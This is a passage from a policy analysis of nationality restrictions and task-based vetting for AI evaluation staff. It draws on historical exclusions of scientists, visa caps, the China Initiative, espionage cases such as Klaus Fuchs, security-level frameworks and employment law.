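The absent scientists would have filed only about 6% of the missing patents themselves. Americans would have filed the rest. Fewer Americans worked in the affected fields, and those who did were less productive, probably because they had fewer good people to work with. This doesn't fully agree with the study of émigré chemists, in which established inventors gained nothing from the newcomers. The difference may be that losing a collaborator harms an inventor's work more than having a newcomer nearby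 helps it.

The estimated effect has changed a lot between drafts. Marginal Revolution's *The Scientific Cost of Immigrant Quotas* (2021) quotes an earlier version of the research with a 68% decline. The revised research still shows a decline, but the estimate more than halved in four years, which makes it a weak basis for any precise forecast.

### When visas run out, some of the jobs leave

AI employers face an annual cap on new H-1B visas, which Congress let fall sharply in 2004. In *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, Glennon (2020) examined how American multinationals responded.

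She compared companies that relied heavily on H-1B workers with companies that didn't, before and after the cap fell. She also compared similar companies that won or lost visas in years when the government had so many applications that it held a lottery, which made the comparison close to a proper experiment. Both methods showed that companies that couldn't get visas hired more people at their foreign offices and opened offices in new countries, mostly in Canada, India and China.

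After the 2004 cut in skilled-worker visas, employment abroad grew 27% more at companies dependent on skilled foreign workers than at less dependent ones, according to NBER's *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (2020). Research jobs moved abroad the most. The average multinational hired 0.4 people abroad for every visa the government refused, and the most international companies hired 0.9.

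Moving work abroad helps less with sensitive evaluation. A company that can't employ a British biologist in San Francisco because of visa limits can employ her in London. But if export law bars her from seeing the model's answers, she needs a licence in London too. Without one, the company loses her skills for that work wherever she lives. It could still move its unrestricted research abroad.

### The China Initiative

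The closest modern comparison is the US Justice Department's China Initiative, which Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched in late 2018. It investigated and prosecuted people but didn't ban anyone from a job. Its effects are still relevant because it made scientists with ties to China worry that their work could ruin them.

The department had serious reasons for the programme. Sessions described "new and evolving threats to our economy", including threats to universities. The department said about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and about 60% of its trade-secret cases had some link to China. In 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of conspiring to steal American aircraft engine technology. Because one government was running the campaign, it would have made little sense for the programme to ignore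 nationality altogether.

The record in universities was much weaker. At least 150 scientists came under investigation, according to the South China Morning Post, and prosecutors charged about two dozen. Many of these cases were about undisclosed jobs or funding. *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans* cites Gang Chen, an MIT professor whose prosecution collapsed. In *The China Initiative must end*, Thorp (2022) wrote that investigators had found little or no evidence of trade secrets reaching China early. As editor of the *Science* journals, Thorp was also speaking for the scientists under investigation.

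The department ended the programme on 23 February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who ran its national security division, said that genuine security concerns had driven the cases, but that grouping them under one country's name had helped create a harmful perception of bias. NIH ran its separate inquiries into grant recipients for longer. *Pandora's Box* reports that NIH's director, Monica Bertagnolli, later acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian researchers.

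#### Departures

In *Caught in the crossfire*, Xie, Lin and colleagues used the addresses on more than 200 million papers to track scientists of Chinese descent who moved from American institutions to foreign ones. Departures rose by 75% after the programme began, and two thirds of those who left went to China, according to a summary by SCCEI, a Stanford research centre that studies China's economy.

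It is hard to know how much of the 75% rise in departures to attribute to prosecutors. Departures had already been rising, China was offering better pay and laboratories at the same time, and the pandemic changed where people could work. Most Chinese-born scientists still planned to stay in the United States, and most leading AI researchers educated in China have stayed too.

The same team surveyed scientists of Chinese descent and received 1,304 replies. *In the aftermath of 'The China Initiative'* (2023) reports that 72% felt unsafe, 61% had considered leaving the country, and 45% avoided applying for federal grants. It also reports that 86% found it harder to recruit top international students than five years earlier. People with strong feelings are more likely to answer such a survey, and considering leaving is much easier than leaving. The grant figure is more worrying because avoiding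 an application takes no effort.

#### Output

Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) examined the NIH inquiries in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*. They compared 35,140 American life scientists who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 whose foreign collaborators were all in other countries. After 2018, the group with Chinese ties published 2.1% fewer papers than expected from the comparison, and citations to its papers fell by 10.1%.

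By July 2021, the known NIH cases involved 214 scientists, but the group whose work declined was more than 160 times as large. Fewer than a third of that group had Asian surnames, though Asian scientists were affected more. The researchers interviewed 12 scientists and heard that some had lost funding, that students and collaborators from China had become harder to find, and that people no longer wanted to start joint projects.

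The decline began in 2019, before the pandemic, and was larger in fields that relied more on NIH money and Chinese partners. This makes the pandemic a less likely explanation, even though China closed its borders for longer than most countries. The drop in citations is harder to interpret, because papers with Chinese co-authors tend to attract readers in China, and a scientist who stops writing them could lose citations without doing worse science. The 2.1% fall in papers is more reliable evidence, though it is small.

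Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, in *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (2023), found that researchers in China who had worked with Americans also suffered, publishing lower-quality papers with weaker co-authors after the programme began. The most productive researchers lost the most. An official who sees science as a contest with China might count these losses as a benefit of the programme, and the studies of American losses don't refute this view. Jia and colleagues found slower growth in the affected fields in both countries.

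#### What later work adds

A more recent study suggests that the suspicion has outlasted the programme. In *Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration*, Furnas, Jia and colleagues (2026) gave American policymakers and scientists research proposals that were identical except for where a key collaborator worked. Both groups were less willing to support a proposal when the collaborator was in China rather than Germany. Many moved from unconditional approval to approval with conditions. The pattern held across scientific fields, and Asian scientists showed it too.

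Some of this may be sensible caution, since a partner in China carries legal and security risks that one in Germany doesn't. The experiment measured the penalty but can't show whether it was too high.

Scientists can also change what they work on, which *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) treats as a way of adapting. But several of the scientists Jia and colleagues interviewed had changed topics because of the tensions and said it had made them less productive. Glennon told R&D World that "quite a big body of work" now shows that losing a collaborator permanently damages a researcher's productivity.

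### Qian Xuesen and Wen Ho Lee

Averages like these obscure the rare person whose departure matters more than those of a thousand others. The standard example is Qian Xuesen, a Chinese engineer who came to the United States in 1935. He helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, worked on American military rockets with a security clearance, and went to Germany in 1945 to question captured rocket scientists for the US government. In 1949 he applied to become an American citizen.

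In 1950 the government withdrew Qian's clearance because the FBI believed he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, which he denied. He decided within weeks to return to China. Officials stopped him from leaving, searched his papers and detained him for about two weeks. They ordered his deportation but kept him in the country for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. They let him go in 1955, during talks with Beijing about American prisoners.

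Qian went on to lead China's missile programme. China tested a missile with a nuclear warhead in 1966 and launched its first satellite in 1970. Dan Kimball, a senior US Navy official who had tried to keep Qian in America, called Qian's treatment the stupidest thing the United States had ever done.

That may be right, but Qian wasn't the programme's only source of help. The Soviet Union gave China missiles and technical advice in the 1950s, and other Chinese scientists had also trained abroad. China would probably have built missiles without him, only later. Even if the US government had never suspected him, he might have gone home eventually, with more recent secrets.

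Wen Ho Lee's case went wrong in another way. Lee, a Taiwanese-born American citizen, worked on nuclear weapons codes at Los Alamos. In the late 1990s investigators suspected him of giving China the design of an American warhead. Los Alamos fired him in March 1999, and in December prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling information, but not with espionage. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement.

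The case then collapsed, and in September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count. The judge apologised to him and said officials had embarrassed the whole nation. In 2006 the government and five news organisations paid him about $1.6 million to settle his lawsuit over press leaks about him.

Lee was at fault for copying weapons codes onto portable tapes, some of which investigators never recovered. But the government had built its case around him before it established where the warhead information came from, which gave any real source more time to hide the evidence. The affair also frightened other people, and Asian American academic groups urged scientists to boycott the weapons laboratories, which needed their skills.

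A single case can show that something is possible, and sometimes how it happens. Qian's case shows that taking away a scientist's access can push him towards a rival. It can't show how often that happens, because people rarely write books about engineers who lost their clearance and took ordinary civilian jobs. The case of Klaus Fuchs, whom Los Alamos trusted and who spied for the Soviet Union, supports the opposite lesson. Such cases are most useful for identifying risks that an average might hide.

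### What an evaluation team would lose

Five costs come up regularly in arguments about evaluation, and the evidence for them is very uneven:

| Possible cost | Nearest evidence | What is still inference |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer qualified testers | Germany's dismissals; CAISI's notices of a severe shortage of candidates | How many tests get worse or don't happen |
| Slower hiring | Years-long vacancies in German mathematics | Whether a citizens-only rule slows hiring at all |
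| Missing languages and regional knowledge | No direct study known | Nearly all of it |
| Less trust abroad in the results | An experiment on American attitudes to Chinese partners | Whether foreign governments care who ran a test |
| Researchers joining rival employers | Departures after 2018; jobs that moved abroad after visa cuts | Whether evaluators behave like academics and multinationals |

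The evidence is strongest for the loss of testers, though none of it comes from evaluation teams. A developer could test for this loss cheaply by giving the same released model to a mixed-nationality team and a citizens-only team for four days each, then counting the dangerous capabilities each team found. Repeating this with several pairs of teams would help separate the effect of nationality rules from luck.

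Excluding foreign researchers may not slow hiring. A citizens-only rule shrinks the pool of candidates, which should make a post harder to fill, but it also spares the employer visa applications, export licences and background checks in countries where records are hard to get. If a job has many good citizen applicants, the rule could make hiring faster. Where security clearance is the main cause of delay, citizens have to wait too. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, asked the Justice Department to ensure that clearance delays don't keep employees of AI companies from information they need.

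Excluding foreign researchers means losing some language skills, but these are easier to replace than knowledge of how things currently work in a country. A tester who grew up in Tehran may notice that a model reveals more in colloquial Persian than in English, but many American citizens also speak Persian, and models can translate. The same tester may know which laboratory supplies are easy to buy in Tehran, and that kind of knowledge goes out of date after a person emigrates. Such local knowledge probably matters more for tests about particular weapons programmes or influence campaigns than for a general test of hacking.

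Excluding foreign researchers could either lower or raise trust in an evaluation. The Indonesian government might doubt an American institute's finding that an American model is safe, and including people from other countries on the team might reassure it. But Furnas and colleagues found that American officials are more wary of identical research when a partner is in China, so some may also discount a test because a Chinese national ran it. Nobody appears to have studied either effect for AI evaluations. Publishing enough of the method for others to repeat the test might build more trust than choosing the team by nationality.

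Some rival employers are foreign. Just Security notes that Beijing recruits through programmes such as Qiming and has approached leading researchers who have no ties to China. It argues, but does not show, that exclusion would push talent abroad, though the departures after 2018 and the visa studies make this plausible. Toner points out that companies' research secrets often amount to a few sentences, so researchers can easily take them to a new employer.

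A foreign tester whom a government institute can't hire may go to an AI developer instead, where the pay is usually better. The country keeps her skills, but the public loses an independent tester to a company under test. She is probably more likely to do this than to move to another continent, since changing employers is much easier, though her visa could complicate that too.

### Are the teams small enough to staff with citizens?

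Many posts on evaluation teams can be filled without foreign researchers. The teams are tiny by the standards of science, and a country with hundreds of thousands of programmers and biologists should be able to find 20 trustworthy citizens. Thousands of engineers could build test software, for example.

It works less well for narrow specialists. Suppose that a post attracts a certain number of qualified applicants, and that each has the same independent chance of being foreign. The chance that an employer finds no qualified citizen is then:

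| Qualified applicants | If 40% of them are foreign | If 60% of them are foreign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | 16% | 36% |
| 3 | 6% | 22% |
| 5 | 1% | 8% |
| 10 | Less than 0.1% | 0.6% |

Whether a citizens-only rule leaves posts empty depends more on the number of qualified applicants for each post than on the size of the team. With ten qualified applicants, the rule almost never leaves a post empty. With three, it does so between 6% and 22% of the time, depending on the share of applicants who are foreign. A team that needs five different specialists, with three qualified applicants for each post, has a 28% chance of at least one gap at the lower foreign share and a 70% chance at the higher one.

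Real applicants aren't independent draws, and an employer with an unfilled post can raise the salary or train someone. Training is a good option if the employer starts a year or two early, but not once the model has arrived for evaluation.

A citizenship rule can leave a post empty, and even when the post is filled, the citizen hired may be the third-best candidate. The difference hardly matters for routine work, but the German departments that suffered were the ones that lost unusually good people.

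### Do findings on whole fields apply to a few posts?

The historical studies measured the effects of exclusions much broader than a restriction on a few jobs. Germany drove scientists out of their profession, and the American quotas kept them out of the United States. A foreign researcher barred from testing AI models for biological weapons capabilities can still work at the same organization, publish papers, train junior researchers and help write harmless benchmarks.

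That difference removes much of the expected harm. Most of the patents lost to the quotas were ones that American scientists would have produced, apparently because they had fewer people to learn from and work with. If foreign researchers stay in the building, most of those benefits should remain. Evaluations also produce confidential reports rather than patents, so outsiders have less to build on. The 30% fall in patenting is therefore a poor estimate of what a team of testers would lose.

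Other parts of the evidence apply better to small teams. A small team can lose its best person as easily as a university can, and may take just as long to find a replacement. People also react to rules that don't apply to them. The quotas exempted professors and students, yet hundreds stayed away. NIH investigated a few hundred scientists, and tens of thousands wrote fewer papers.

Whether a restriction on evaluation posts would frighten people in the same way depends on how visible and broad it is. A student in Bangalore is unlikely to hear that one chemical weapons test is closed to her, but she may well have heard about the June directive against Anthropic. Toner told senators that companies need legal room for intensive vetting and monitoring, but asked for "a scalpel" rather than "a sledgehammer of anti-immigrant measures".

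## Can access be graded by task instead of by nationality?

To grade access by task, an employer assesses how much harm a person could do in each job, then decides how closely to vet whoever holds it. American agencies already grade national security posts by potential damage under the federal regulation *Sensitivity level designations and investigative requirements* (eCFR), but nearly all of those posts are closed to foreigners. Several groups now want AI companies to use the same method for workforces that include foreigners.

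### Five levels of access

The most detailed public design comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from AI developers. SL5, or Security Level 5, means protection that could plausibly stop the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, preliminary draft, March 2026) assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion. It gives every post one of five levels according to its access to protected models and critical systems.

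| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Background form; confidentiality agreement; periodic criminal record checks; account audits |
| 3 | Reports of foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Interviews with the person and their referees; notice of travel; two-person approval for critical operations |
| 5 (people who look after the weights) | Special rules for handling weights; intensive monitoring; restrictions after leaving the job |

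Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the government's questionnaire, and the employer checks it against sources that a private company can lawfully use. This is a lot to ask of someone at level 1. The frequency of rescreening varies little, from every 18 months at level 1 to every 13 months at level 5. The levels differ much more in monitoring and in what a person is allowed to do alone.

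Two people must approve any operation on the weights, and at least one must be at level 5. Only level 5 staff can enter the most secure rooms without an escort, and two authorised people must be in those rooms at all times.

Most of this would be excessive for an outside evaluator who works through an API and never has the weights. The levels are also based on access to models and critical systems, so they are a poor guide to vetting people who handle hazardous information. A virologist could write a complete answer key on dangerous pathogens without using a protected model. An evaluation organization that adopted the five levels would need a separate rule for this kind of work.

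Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting is enough at the highest level or the government has to help. They also don't settle what would count as equivalent screening for people who aren't US citizens, and that question may matter more for a team of mixed nationalities.

People who undergo deep vetting must answer intrusive questions and may need approval before going to a conference abroad, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes. An employer that requires this of everyone will probably lose some people who would never have handled anything sensitive.

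### Government checks, with or without a clearance

Gekker and colleagues want the government to help vet staff at AI companies. Their experts ranked this tenth for cost-effectiveness.

The agenda describes two ways to do this. The government could extend formal security clearances to AI researchers in sensitive roles, or run selected parts of a clearance investigation, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence, without issuing a clearance.

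The choice makes a big difference to foreign researchers. The United States grants security clearances almost entirely to citizens, so the first option would restore a citizenship requirement for every post it covered. A tailored check could cover a Canadian or an Indian, if the government agreed to run it and had useful records. Gekker and colleagues don't say how either option would treat non-citizens.

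A citizenship rule can also apply only to certain security levels. The Government of Canada requires citizenship for posts at the Top Secret and Enhanced Top Secret levels. An evaluator could likewise require it only for the one or two people who need classified intelligence.

Nevo, a senior author of the same agenda, suggests in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that CISA and DCSA design a screening process for AI staff with sensitive access. Nevo accepts that this may need exceptions to employment law and cites the nuclear power rules as a precedent.

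### Checking contacts and conduct

Companies that handle export-controlled technology already have a tool for grading access, the technology control plan. BIS looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. An employer applying for a deemed-export licence must submit one with its application.

Just Security adapts these plans to AI developers and proposes three levels of screening. Most employees would only have their immigration status verified and their names checked against government watchlists. People who query unreleased models or run CBRN or cyber evaluations would also have their foreign contacts reviewed. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would undergo something close to a clearance investigation, with a detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting and criteria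 adapted from SEAD-4.

The contacts review comes from section 126.18 of the ITAR, the exemption for approved foreign employers that Just Security cites as a precedent. eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees* lists travel, business ties and contact with a government's agents, as well as a home in a restricted country, pay from that country, continued allegiance to it, and recent or continuing contact with its nationals. The employer must keep its screening records for five years.

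Nationality alone doesn't disqualify anyone under this rule. But an employee who has substantive contacts with people from China or another country on the strictest list is considered a diversion risk unless the State Department decides otherwise. The literal wording could cover a Chinese engineer who phones her mother every week.

The Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2011), the notice that introduced the rule, said that family ties alone would not rule someone out if they posed no risk of diversion. It called for full disclosure of travel and a separate judgement on each case, with closer scrutiny of contacts with foreign officials. A nervous employer could still turn this case-by-case review into a ban on Chinese staff, because it takes the blame if it clears the wrong person.

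The same notice contains a good argument for reviewing people's contacts instead of their nationality. One commenter wanted to keep the old nationality test and cited three recent prosecutions, of Chi Mak, Greg Chung and Noshir Gowadia. The department replied that all three were naturalised Americans, so the nationality rule under discussion would not have affected them, and that all three would have failed a contacts review. That last claim is easier to make with hindsight, because a review finds only the contacts that someone discloses or the employer can discover.

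Section 126.18 also still uses nationality. Employees who are nationals only of NATO or EU countries, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland can qualify without a contacts review if they meet conditions such as signing a confidentiality agreement. The review is for employers whose local law prevents them from using this nationality-based route. Foreign companies had complained that sorting staff by nationality conflicted with human rights law in their own countries.

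### Work that needs less trust

An employer can also arrange an evaluation so that no single person can do much damage. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends giving people only the access their work requires, dividing critical tasks among them, and requiring two administrators for the most sensitive operations. These ordinary security practices work the same way regardless of a person's nationality.

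**Access without weights**, usually through an API, protects the model from being copied. Nevo suggests limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights, and Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit on the connection. One terabyte of weights would take about 22 hours to copy at 100 megabits per second, but more than two and a half years at 0.1 megabits per second. Such a limit would not stop hazardous text from getting out, because a laboratory protocol might fill only a few pages.

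**Split test sets** protect the questions and answers. If a biological test covers how to obtain, grow and store a pathogen, three specialists could each write one part, so that none of them has the whole set. This helps when the danger comes from combining the parts, but it does little if one answer is dangerous on its own.

**Restricted grading** limits who can read the model's hazardous answers. Software sends them directly to a few deeply vetted graders, and everyone else sees only scores. But a tester who can't read an answer has trouble working out why the model failed or how to improve the prompt, so the test may miss a real capability. On the most dangerous topics, graders probably have to do the prompting themselves, while colleagues prepare the tools using harmless subjects.

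**Logged sessions** protect against testers misusing a model that has no safeguards. Just Security recommends logging both prompts and answers, because a model can produce controlled information that was never in a file. A second tester can also read the log to check whether the first one really tried, which can help expose sabotage. But the log is another copy of every hazardous answer, so whoever reviews it needs the same vetting as a grader.

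**Two-person approval** protects against a single rash or dishonest act, such as copying weights, removing a safeguard or deleting a log. It is impractical for routine prompting, because nobody can approve thousands of prompts a day. It also fails if the two people conspire or if the second approves everything without looking. Rotating the pairs makes conspiracy harder.

### A team of twenty

A hypothetical American evaluator has 20 staff, eight of them foreign nationals, and is about to run a CBRN evaluation and a cyber evaluation on an unreleased model. It works through an API, so nobody has the weights. It could divide the work like this:

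| Work | People | Foreign nationals | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build test software on released models, write harmless questions, run the office | 5 | 2 | Identity, immigration status and watchlists |
| Run cyber tests on simulated networks | 4 | 2 | Contacts review |
| Run biological tests without seeing hazardous answers | 3 | 1 | Contacts review |
| Analyse scores and draft the report | 2 | 1 | Contacts review |
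| Write and grade hazardous CBRN questions | 3 | 1 | Deep vetting |
| Confirm unfixed flaws in real products | 2 | 1 | Deep vetting |
| Manage accounts and logs | 1 | 0 | Deep vetting |

Six of the 20 posts need deep vetting. This is stricter than Just Security's scheme, which would give most evaluators only a contacts review, because an answer key or an unfixed flaw can do harm even without the model weights. The account manager needs a grader's approval to open hazardous files.

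Even the five people in the lowest group need a proper identity check. Gekker and colleagues describe North Korean operatives who got American IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated images, sometimes using "laptop farms" to reach company systems.

None of the 20 posts inherently requires citizenship. If one CBRN grader has to consult classified intelligence, that post requires a clearance, which in practice means it needs a citizen. The foreign grader may need an export licence, and if she is a Chinese national without a green card, she probably has to move to other work. The flaw specialist might need a licence too. So the team would keep at least six of its eight foreign members in their current jobs and could probably find other work for the remaining two, whereas a rule barring all foreign nationals would remove all eight.

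The earlier illustrative rates, 1 in 10,000 a year for citizens and five times that for foreign nationals, allow a rough comparison of risk. The table gives the expected number of malicious insiders per year who could reach each asset:

| Asset | Everyone shares access | Only citizens, who all share access | Mixed team, access by task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous CBRN answers | 0.0052 | 0.0020 | 0.0007 |
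| Unfixed software flaws | 0.0052 | 0.0020 | 0.0006 |
| Model without safeguards | 0.0052 | 0.0020 | 0.0033 |

For the CBRN answers, the mixed team has two citizens and one foreigner with access, so the risk is 2 × 0.0001 + 1 × 0.0005 = 0.0007. That is about a third of the risk from 20 citizens who share everything. Cutting the number of people with access from 20 to three matters more here than their nationality does.

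For the model itself, however, grading by task leaves more risk than the citizens-only rule, because thirteen people need to use it without safeguards and five of them are foreign. If the three people who run the biological tests could only start prepared scripts, not type their own prompts, the risk would fall to 0.0026, still above the 0.0020 under the citizens-only rule. The team would have to rely on logs and the contacts review, neither of which the table accounts for.

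An employer could also combine the two and let only citizens grade CBRN answers. That would lower the first figure from 0.0007 to 0.0003, or one fewer insider every 2,500 years. This is a poor trade if the foreign grader is the best virologist on the team, but the employer loses almost nothing if three equally good citizens are available, leaving aside any legal costs.

### What employment law allows

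A private American employer usually can't adopt a citizens-only rule, because the Immigration and Nationality Act bars most employers from discriminating by citizenship status when they hire or fire. The Act protects citizens, most green card holders, refugees and asylees. An employer can require citizenship only where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it.

Some companies have broken this law because they thought export rules required it. Aero Precision, a firearm manufacturer, considered only citizens and green card holders for jobs. The Justice Department pointed out that refugees and asylees are also US persons under the ITAR, so the rules gave the company no reason to exclude them. The settlement required Aero Precision to train its staff, review its policies and accept monitoring.

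Until at least 2021, General Motors required green card holders to show a foreign passport before they could start work. It had mixed its export control checks with the separate check that every employer makes of a person's right to work. The company agreed to pay $365,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *GM Settles Immigration-Based Discrimination Claims for $365,000* (2023). The Justice Department says that complying with export controls doesn't change employers' duties under the law against immigration-based discrimination.

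The law firm Hogan Lovells reported in 2024 that some employers had successfully challenged the department's authority to enforce these provisions. Enforcement has therefore become less certain, but that is a weak reason for an evaluator to ignore the provisions.

People on work visas have less protection because the immigration law's ban on citizenship discrimination does not cover them, although some courts have let non-citizens sue under an older civil rights statute. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employers with 15 or more staff, bars discrimination by national origin. An evaluator that rejected only its Chinese applicants could therefore face a claim. Rejecting every visa holder might carry less legal risk, which can lead a cautious employer to choose the broader exclusion.

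Grading by task fits these rules better than a hiring ban. The immigration law mainly covers hiring and firing, rather than who does which task afterwards. Title VII also covers assignments, so the employer should ask everyone in a post the same questions. Asking only Chinese-born staff about foreign relatives would amount to grading by nationality.

California law complicates the checks themselves. Under the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone's background must disclose what the inquiry covers, get written permission and let the person request a copy of the report. According to Just Security, Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told senators that these rules can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because they shouldn't show a candidate a counterintelligence assessment.

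Just Security suggests that Congress override the procedural parts of such laws for a small set of sensitive AI jobs. An innocent person could then lose the right to a copy of the report, which may be her only chance to find out that the investigator has confused her with someone else. Thiergart and colleagues also list California and Illinois as places where it may be difficult to monitor staff. Illinois has a strict law on biometric data.

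In Britain, the Equality Act treats nationality as part of race, so an employer can't normally reject someone for being Chinese. The Act allows proportionate steps to safeguard national security, but it is unclear how far a private evaluator could rely on that. EU law stops employers from favouring their own nationals over those of other member states, except in some public posts. The EU's racial equality directive doesn't cover nationality, so an Indian applicant in Paris depends more on French law. Data protection law in both Britain and the EU restricts what private employers can do with criminal records.

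### Do the tiers hold?

Hazardous information can spread through everyday work. An engineer may need to read a transcript to fix the crash it caused, or a grader may ask a colleague what an odd answer means. After a few months, half the team may have seen material meant for three people, even though nobody intended a breach.

In the example, the 17 people who aren't CBRN graders account for 0.0045 expected insiders a year. If a fraction *L* of them can in fact reach the hazardous answers, the total risk is 0.0007 + 0.0045*L*. The risk for a citizens-only team that shares everything is 0.0020, so task-based access is safer as long as *L* is below about 29%, or five of the 17. The comparison depends on the assumed rates, but an evaluator could measure *L* by counting how many people opened restricted files in the past year.

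Absences disrupt small teams more. If two graders must both be present and each is away one working day in ten, they can work on only 81% of days. With three graders, at least two are available on 97% of days. The difference matters in a four-day evaluation, and the employer has to vet the third grader before the model arrives. A team of five probably can't divide its work this way. It could borrow a grader, decline the most hazardous tests or vet everyone deeply. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict personnel security can create single points of failure, slow research and put off talented people.

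The most serious objection is that private vetters can't see intelligence files. Delaney and colleagues write that even world-class personnel security can't eliminate the risk, and that foreign agents are especially hard to catch. Thiergart and colleagues recommend two-person approval partly because they expect private vetting to miss sophisticated adversaries.

Tiers reduce the number of people who need deep checks. In the example, the employer needs them for six people instead of 20, so it can spend more on each. It would also wrongly suspect fewer colleagues. At the false-positive rate in the earlier polygraph example, a check would flag about one innocent person a year among the six, compared with about three in the whole team. A government that offers vetting help under NSPM-11 might also be more willing to search its files for six names than for a whole company.

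Britain already divides personnel security between the state and private employers. The UK Government's *IPSA Accreditation Guide* (2021) describes a scheme that assesses how well firms look after staff who need national security vetting. The employer handles screening before the vetting, then monitoring, welfare and discipline, and the state does the vetting. An organization that evaluates AI could take on the employer's share now, but the vetting requires a government willing to search its files on a foreigner who has no clearance and may never qualify for one.

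## Can seconded outside staff fill the gap?

An evaluator that can't hire a specialist may be able to borrow one through a secondment, in which a person works temporarily at one organization while still employed by another. The host gets someone who is already trained and sometimes vetted, which is a large advantage when a developer wants results within days of providing a model.

Secondment doesn't change anyone's nationality, however. A British biologist on loan to a developer in San Francisco is still a foreign person under US export law. Secondment therefore helps mainly with shortages of skills and of cleared staff. It avoids a nationality rule only if the rule applies to the host's employees but not its visitors.

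### Who is responsible for a borrowed worker?

A secondee normally stays under contract to her home employer, and only that employer can dismiss her. The host directs her daily work, decides what she may see and can send her back. The two organizations have to negotiate everything else, including who pays and who owns what she finds. A vague agreement can make an investigation harder. If she copies a restricted file, for example, the host has the access logs but can't discipline her.

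AI evaluation has three different uses for secondment:

| | Cleared staff lent to an evaluator | Outside experts lent to a government | Outside evaluators placed inside a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Weapons chemist from a national laboratory | University virologist at a government institute | METR staff at Anthropic |
| Employer, who alone can dismiss her | The laboratory | The university | The evaluator |
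| Who vets her | The government, already | The host government | The evaluator, plus any checks the developer requires |
| Who directs the work | The host evaluator | The host government | The evaluator |
| Who pays | Negotiable | Negotiable | The evaluator, sometimes with the developer's money |
| Who owns the findings | The host, except classified parts | The host government | The evaluator, subject to agreed redactions |

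Lending cleared staff is difficult because a clearance belongs to a person and a particular need for access. A Los Alamos chemist with a Q clearance could spend a month at a small evaluator, but she couldn't discuss Restricted Data with uncleared colleagues or enter it into their computers. Even telling them that a model's answer is wrong might reveal something classified.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the US weapons laboratories, avoids this problem by testing models itself. It began assessing Anthropic's Claude models for nuclear risks in 2024. It then gave the company a list of indicators that help separate worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. Anthropic used the list to build an automatic filter and in August 2025 reported 96% accuracy in preliminary tests.

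In effect, Anthropic got the judgement of NNSA's specialists while the specialists stayed at NNSA. Anthropic's engineers, foreign or American, could build the filter without nuclear clearances. But nobody outside the government can check the classified part of the work, so Anthropic has to trust that NNSA chose the right indicators.

### What each side assumed about Klaus Fuchs

The arrangement that brought Klaus Fuchs to Los Alamos shows what can go wrong when a host relies on the lender's vetting. Fuchs, a German physicist and Communist Party member, fled to Britain in 1933 and joined the British atomic bomb project in 1941. MI5 had a report from a German consulate that he was a communist, and an informant among the refugees said much the same. But its officers thought the evidence was weak, and the project badly needed physicists. By the time Fuchs became a British subject in 1942, he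 had been passing secrets to Soviet intelligence for about a year.

He travelled to the United States in late 1943 with the British Mission, the group of scientists Britain lent to the American project, and reached Los Alamos in August 1944. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, later wrote that he had asked Britain to confirm that it had investigated these scientists as thoroughly as the Americans investigated their own. Britain gave the assurance and Groves accepted it, partly because checking the scientists again would have insulted an ally.

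Britain had done nothing so thorough. One MI5 officer reasoned that Fuchs would be safer in America, away from his communist friends, and advised against mentioning his politics to the Americans. So Groves thought he was relying on a deep investigation, while the people with the relevant information saw no need to share it.

Two checks that each catch half of all spies together catch three quarters, if their errors are unrelated. The Americans had only one check, and it was much weaker than they believed. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the plutonium bomb and confessed only in 1950, after American codebreakers had found references to him in Soviet messages.

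A citizenship requirement didn't help either. The Americans expected members of the mission to be British subjects, so Britain naturalised the Austrian-born physicist Otto Frisch within days. Joseph Rotblat, who was not a spy, needed an exception because he wouldn't give up his Polish citizenship. The mission's two dozen or so scientists also did valuable work on the bomb, which would have been lost if the Americans had refused them all.

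Allies still recognise each other's clearances, and an AI institute that borrows staff from another country will probably have to do the same. But it can also ask the lending government which records it searched, how recently, and whether any concerns remain unresolved. Some governments would refuse to answer the last question, and the institute could then limit the person's access.

### International inspectors

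The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites around the world, employs its own inspectors and also uses "cost-free experts". Their governments pay for them while they work under the agency's direction, mostly on equipment, analysis and training. This gives the agency skills it couldn't otherwise afford. But countries with large nuclear industries can offer more experts. An expert who hopes to return to a government laboratory also has a reason not to annoy that government.

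The United Nations commission that inspected Iraq's weapons programmes in the 1990s relied much more on staff lent by governments. In 1999, newspapers reported that American intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and the reports made that accusation much harder to dismiss. When the UN replaced the commission later that year, it made the new inspectors UN employees.

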